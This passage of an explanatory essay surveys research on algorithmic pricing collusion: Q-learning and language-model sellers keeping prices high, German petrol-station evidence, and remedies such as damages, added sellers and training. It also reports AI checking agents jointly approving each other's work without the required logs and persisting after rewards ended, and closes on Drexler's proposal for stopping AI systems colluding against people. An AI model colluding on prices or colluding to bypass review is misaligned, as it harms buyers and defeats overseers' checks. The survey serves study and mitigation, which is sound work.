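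A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then face a rival that had trained against a different opponent. When Calvano and colleagues took programs that had already learned to collude and matched them with new rivals, the profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2. The programs recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

Q-learning may also be unusually prone to high prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven other standard learning programs in a market where all customers buy from the cheapest seller. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 possible pairings ended near the competitive price.

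Language models largely remove the objection about time, because they are already trained. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports an experiment in which pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in a market like Calvano and colleagues'. The agents received past prices and their own profits and could leave notes for themselves, but they weren't told that their competitor was a program. They soon charged more than the competitive price.

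How far the agents raised prices depended on a few words in their instructions. One version included a reminder not to undermine profitability, and the other included a note that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but profits under the first were close to those of a monopoly. Neither version suggested collusion or retaliation, so a seller could write the first one with no intention of colluding. Fish and colleagues later found similar results with GPT-5.2.

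The prospect of retaliation seems to be part of the reason. Fish and colleagues went back to early points in finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price than it originally had.

This behaviour is not inevitable, however. Bichler and colleagues found that language models kept prices high when they set a new price every period and could see their rivals' past prices. When the models revised their prices only occasionally, based on a summary of their own profits, prices moved towards the competitive level. The way a firm connects a model to the market can therefore matter as much as the model itself.

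### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to a public database in real time. The government wanted to help motorists find cheap fuel, but the database also lets a station's software detect a rival's price cut almost at once.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, could not observe which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly in several ways within a few weeks, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to competitors. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that affect their profits, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's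 stations that had adopted, since a brand's head office often helps its stations buy new technology.

Adopting a pricing algorithm raised a station's margin, the difference between the retail and wholesale price, by about 15 percent on average (summarised in Clark and Ershov 2023). In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 percent higher where all had adopted one than where none had. Margins did not rise where only some had.

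The pattern suggests that the programs softened competition and didn't just help each station predict demand, because better predictions should also have helped a lone adopter. In a 2021 version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues reported that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted, which fits this explanation if the programs needed time to learn. Stations in these markets also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

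Margins rose where both stations in a pair used pricing software, but not where only one or neither did. Parity alone can't explain the rise, because two stations without software are also equals. The rise seems to have depended on having two programs that could punish each other quickly. The study doesn't establish whether rivals had bought the same software. If they had, the supplier might have coordinated prices for both, and the result would be weaker evidence about independent programs.

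### Unequal speed can raise prices without collusion

Buyers would still not be safe from high prices if one seller had much better technology than the rest. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large online retailers in the United States. Two retailers could change their prices within an hour, one did so daily and two only once a week. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10 percent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30 percent more.

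An example shows how a difference in speed can raise every price. Suppose two shops have no costs, and each sells a quantity equal to 12 minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. If they choose prices simultaneously, both charge 4 and earn 32. Now suppose one shop can change its price at any time, while the other must fix its price for a week. The slow shop knows that its rival will respond to a low price by charging a low price too, so it has less to gain from cutting and charges 4.29. The fast shop's best response is to charge 4.07. The slow shop now earns 32.1 and the fast one 33.2, so both are better off and every customer pays more.

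This isn't collusion, because neither shop is punishing the other or giving up a profitable price cut. Brown and MacKay fitted a model of this kind to their five retailers and estimated that average prices were 5 percent higher, and profits 10 percent higher, than if all five had set prices simultaneously. In their model, firms that can choose their speed choose different speeds, which suggests that competition won't necessarily produce parity in technology.

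Brown and MacKay also show that when every seller commits to a program that reacts to rivals' prices, prices can rise even without a scheme of rewards and punishments. They think the German petrol stations' margins could reflect either collusion or this kind of commitment. The slow rise in margins suggests learned collusion, but motorists pay more in either case.

### Which differences between sellers help buyers

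Some differences between sellers disrupt collusion far more than others. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested such differences one at a time, mostly using agents that ran on DeepSeek-R1. They made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
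| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller model | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Equality in patience and information helped the sellers collude, as the theory of repeated games predicts. A short-sighted seller gives little weight to future punishment, and a seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't tell when to punish. Equality alone didn't produce collusion, since two short-sighted sellers competed fully.

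A gap in capability gave buyers almost no protection. The larger model set a high price first and the smaller one followed, so they colluded nearly as much as two identical models, though they took longer to get there. People usually have this kind of inequality in mind when they compare AI systems, and it reduced collusion the least.

Using models from different companies may not help much either. Lee tested cheap models from four companies in various combinations in the four-seller market. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79 percent of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, Gemini sellers 72 percent and DeepSeek sellers 24 percent. GPT sellers captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the most profitable level, which did not benefit customers.

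Mixed markets as a whole were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. Only the market with one model from each company was significantly less collusive than the average uniform market. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the high price, and Claude and DeepSeek earned more by charging a few cents less. Like the pecking orders among reinforcement-learning agents, these roles prevented conflict but benefited some agents more than others.

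These are all laboratory results. Keppo and colleagues note that firms started using language models for pricing too recently for much public data to exist. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun to use generative AI in pricing, so field studies like the German one may soon be possible.

### Habits that outlast their reward

A regulator that discovers collusion might remove the reward for it or replace one of the programs. *Sticky Collusion* tests both remedies on agents that check each other's work instead of selling anything. Under the rules, an agent may approve its partner's work only after reading the complete log of how the partner did it. The logs are far too long to send, so the rules always require rejection. But agents earn points for judging the work correctly, and the work is usually sound, so approving it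 usually earns points. After a few rounds, most pairs approve each other's work without the log, which the study counts as collusion.

Pairs of agents kept breaking the rule together even after a notice told them that they would earn no more points. Pairs running on GPT-6 Luna did so in 56 percent of episodes, pairs running on DeepSeek models in 100 percent, and pairs running on Gemini models in 97 percent. Deducting 10 points for each improper approval made no significant difference. Wiping both agents' memories ended the practice in every pair.

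Replacing one agent only partly stopped the rule-breaking. If the reward had stopped, the newcomer never broke the rule, but its partner still broke it in most of its verdicts. If the reward continued, the newcomer usually learned to break the rule too, and did so within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs in which it ran on a different company's model. But when Calvano and colleagues matched their programs with new rivals, most of the collusion disappeared at once. These agents had learned a general lesson, that a summary is good enough, while a Q-learning program learns how to respond to one particular rival.

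The comparison with cartels is imperfect because an agent in this experiment earns more by approving sound work whatever its partner does. It gives nothing up and needs no threat to make it comply. The experiment therefore shows that a shared bad habit can persist, but not that a price-fixing arrangement would. The study also piloted two market games, but they provided no usable test because fresh agents didn't reliably compete.

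### Warnings, damages and training

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared three remedies in a market with two language-model sellers. Adding a warning to the instructions lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Making the sellers pay expected damages brought prices close to that level and removed the difference between the two versions of the instructions that Fish and colleagues had used. Adding a seller, a "random entrant", had the strongest effect and pushed prices below the competitive level calculated for a market with such an entrant.

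Damages, unlike a fixed fine, grow with the overcharge. Suppose a regulator catches one cartel in five and makes it repay three times what it overcharged. Each extra dollar of overcharge then costs the sellers 60 cents on average, so they keep only 40. A fixed fine may deter sellers from forming a cartel, but it gives an existing cartel no reason to charge less because the fine is the same however high the price.

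These results come from one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which colluded less than GPT-4 to begin with. Garra also knew the exact competitive price, which a real regulator would have to estimate. But other work has found similar results. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which firms run by language models chose how much to produce. Telling them not to collude did not reduce collusion, while an outside enforcement mechanism did.

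Training can change the agents themselves. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of mutual checking as *Sticky Collusion* and first showed why ordinary rewards lead agents to approve work without evidence. If a partner's work is correct with probability p and a correct verdict earns 10 points, approving without evidence earns 10p on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). The incentive to stop checking therefore grows as the agents become more competent. In the paper's tests p was about 0.87, so approving without evidence, which broke the rule, earned 8.7 points on average, while rejecting earned 1.3.

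Luo and colleagues therefore trained a model with a reward that depended on whether the agent had evidence for its verdict. An agent that had received the full log gained a point for a correct verdict and lost one for a wrong one. Without the log, it lost a point for approving and nothing for rejecting. In tests on new tasks, the share of episodes in which both agents broke the rule fell from 65 to 1 percent, with no detectable loss of skill at the tasks. A trained agent also followed the rule when its partner was untrained and approved everything.

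It would be harder to train sellers this way. Luo and colleagues could use a simple program to check whether a log had arrived, but no such test separates a collusive price from one that reflects high costs. *Sticky Collusion* reports an even simpler fix for the checking agents. Once they could send complete logs, they read them and rejected nearly all faulty work. Allowing complete logs removed the cause of the problem, whereas sellers will always earn more if they can all keep prices high.

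### From cartels to collusion against humans

At worst, AI systems might cooperate against people in general. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for early work on nanotechnology, has argued that people can prevent this without having to trust any single system. In the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* and the 2022 essay *Applying superintelligence without collusion*, Drexler proposed that people have many AI systems suggest solutions, criticise one another's suggestions and check the results. To deceive their users, the systems would all have to support the same deception, and one honest critic could expose it. People can make such collusion fragile by using many systems with different training, knowledge and aims, and by limiting what they remember and say to one another.

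The pricing experiments support some of these conditions more than others. Adding agents helped in Keppo and colleagues' study, where collusion nearly vanished with five, although three colluded more than two. Wiping memory ended the improper approvals in *Sticky Collusion*. Limits on communication seem less promising, because none of the sellers in the studies by Calvano, Fish, Keppo or Lee could exchange messages, yet seeing one another's prices was enough for many of them to collude.

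Diversity in aims or information helped much more than diversity in the model's developer or size. Even the most varied sellers in these experiments shared an interest in high prices. Drexler proposes systems whose tasks put them at odds, such as one that gains by finding faults in another's work. An experiment closer to this proposal would add agents that buy for customers and gain from exposing a cartel. Because the pricing studies lacked such agents, they probably underestimate how well diversity could work.

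In other respects a cartel is an easy case for the public, because everyone can see prices and economists can estimate what they would be under competition. People who asked several advanced systems for a medical treatment or a security plan might have no comparable way to tell whether the systems were giving their best work, and an honest critic would help only if people could recognise that the critic was right.

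Drexler's conditions also differ from parity. Equally strong systems with the same aim may collude easily, and a weak system can expose a strong one if it has the right aim and information. But someone must choose those aims and keep the systems separate, so Drexler's plan, like Brin's, depends on people who still have the authority to do so.
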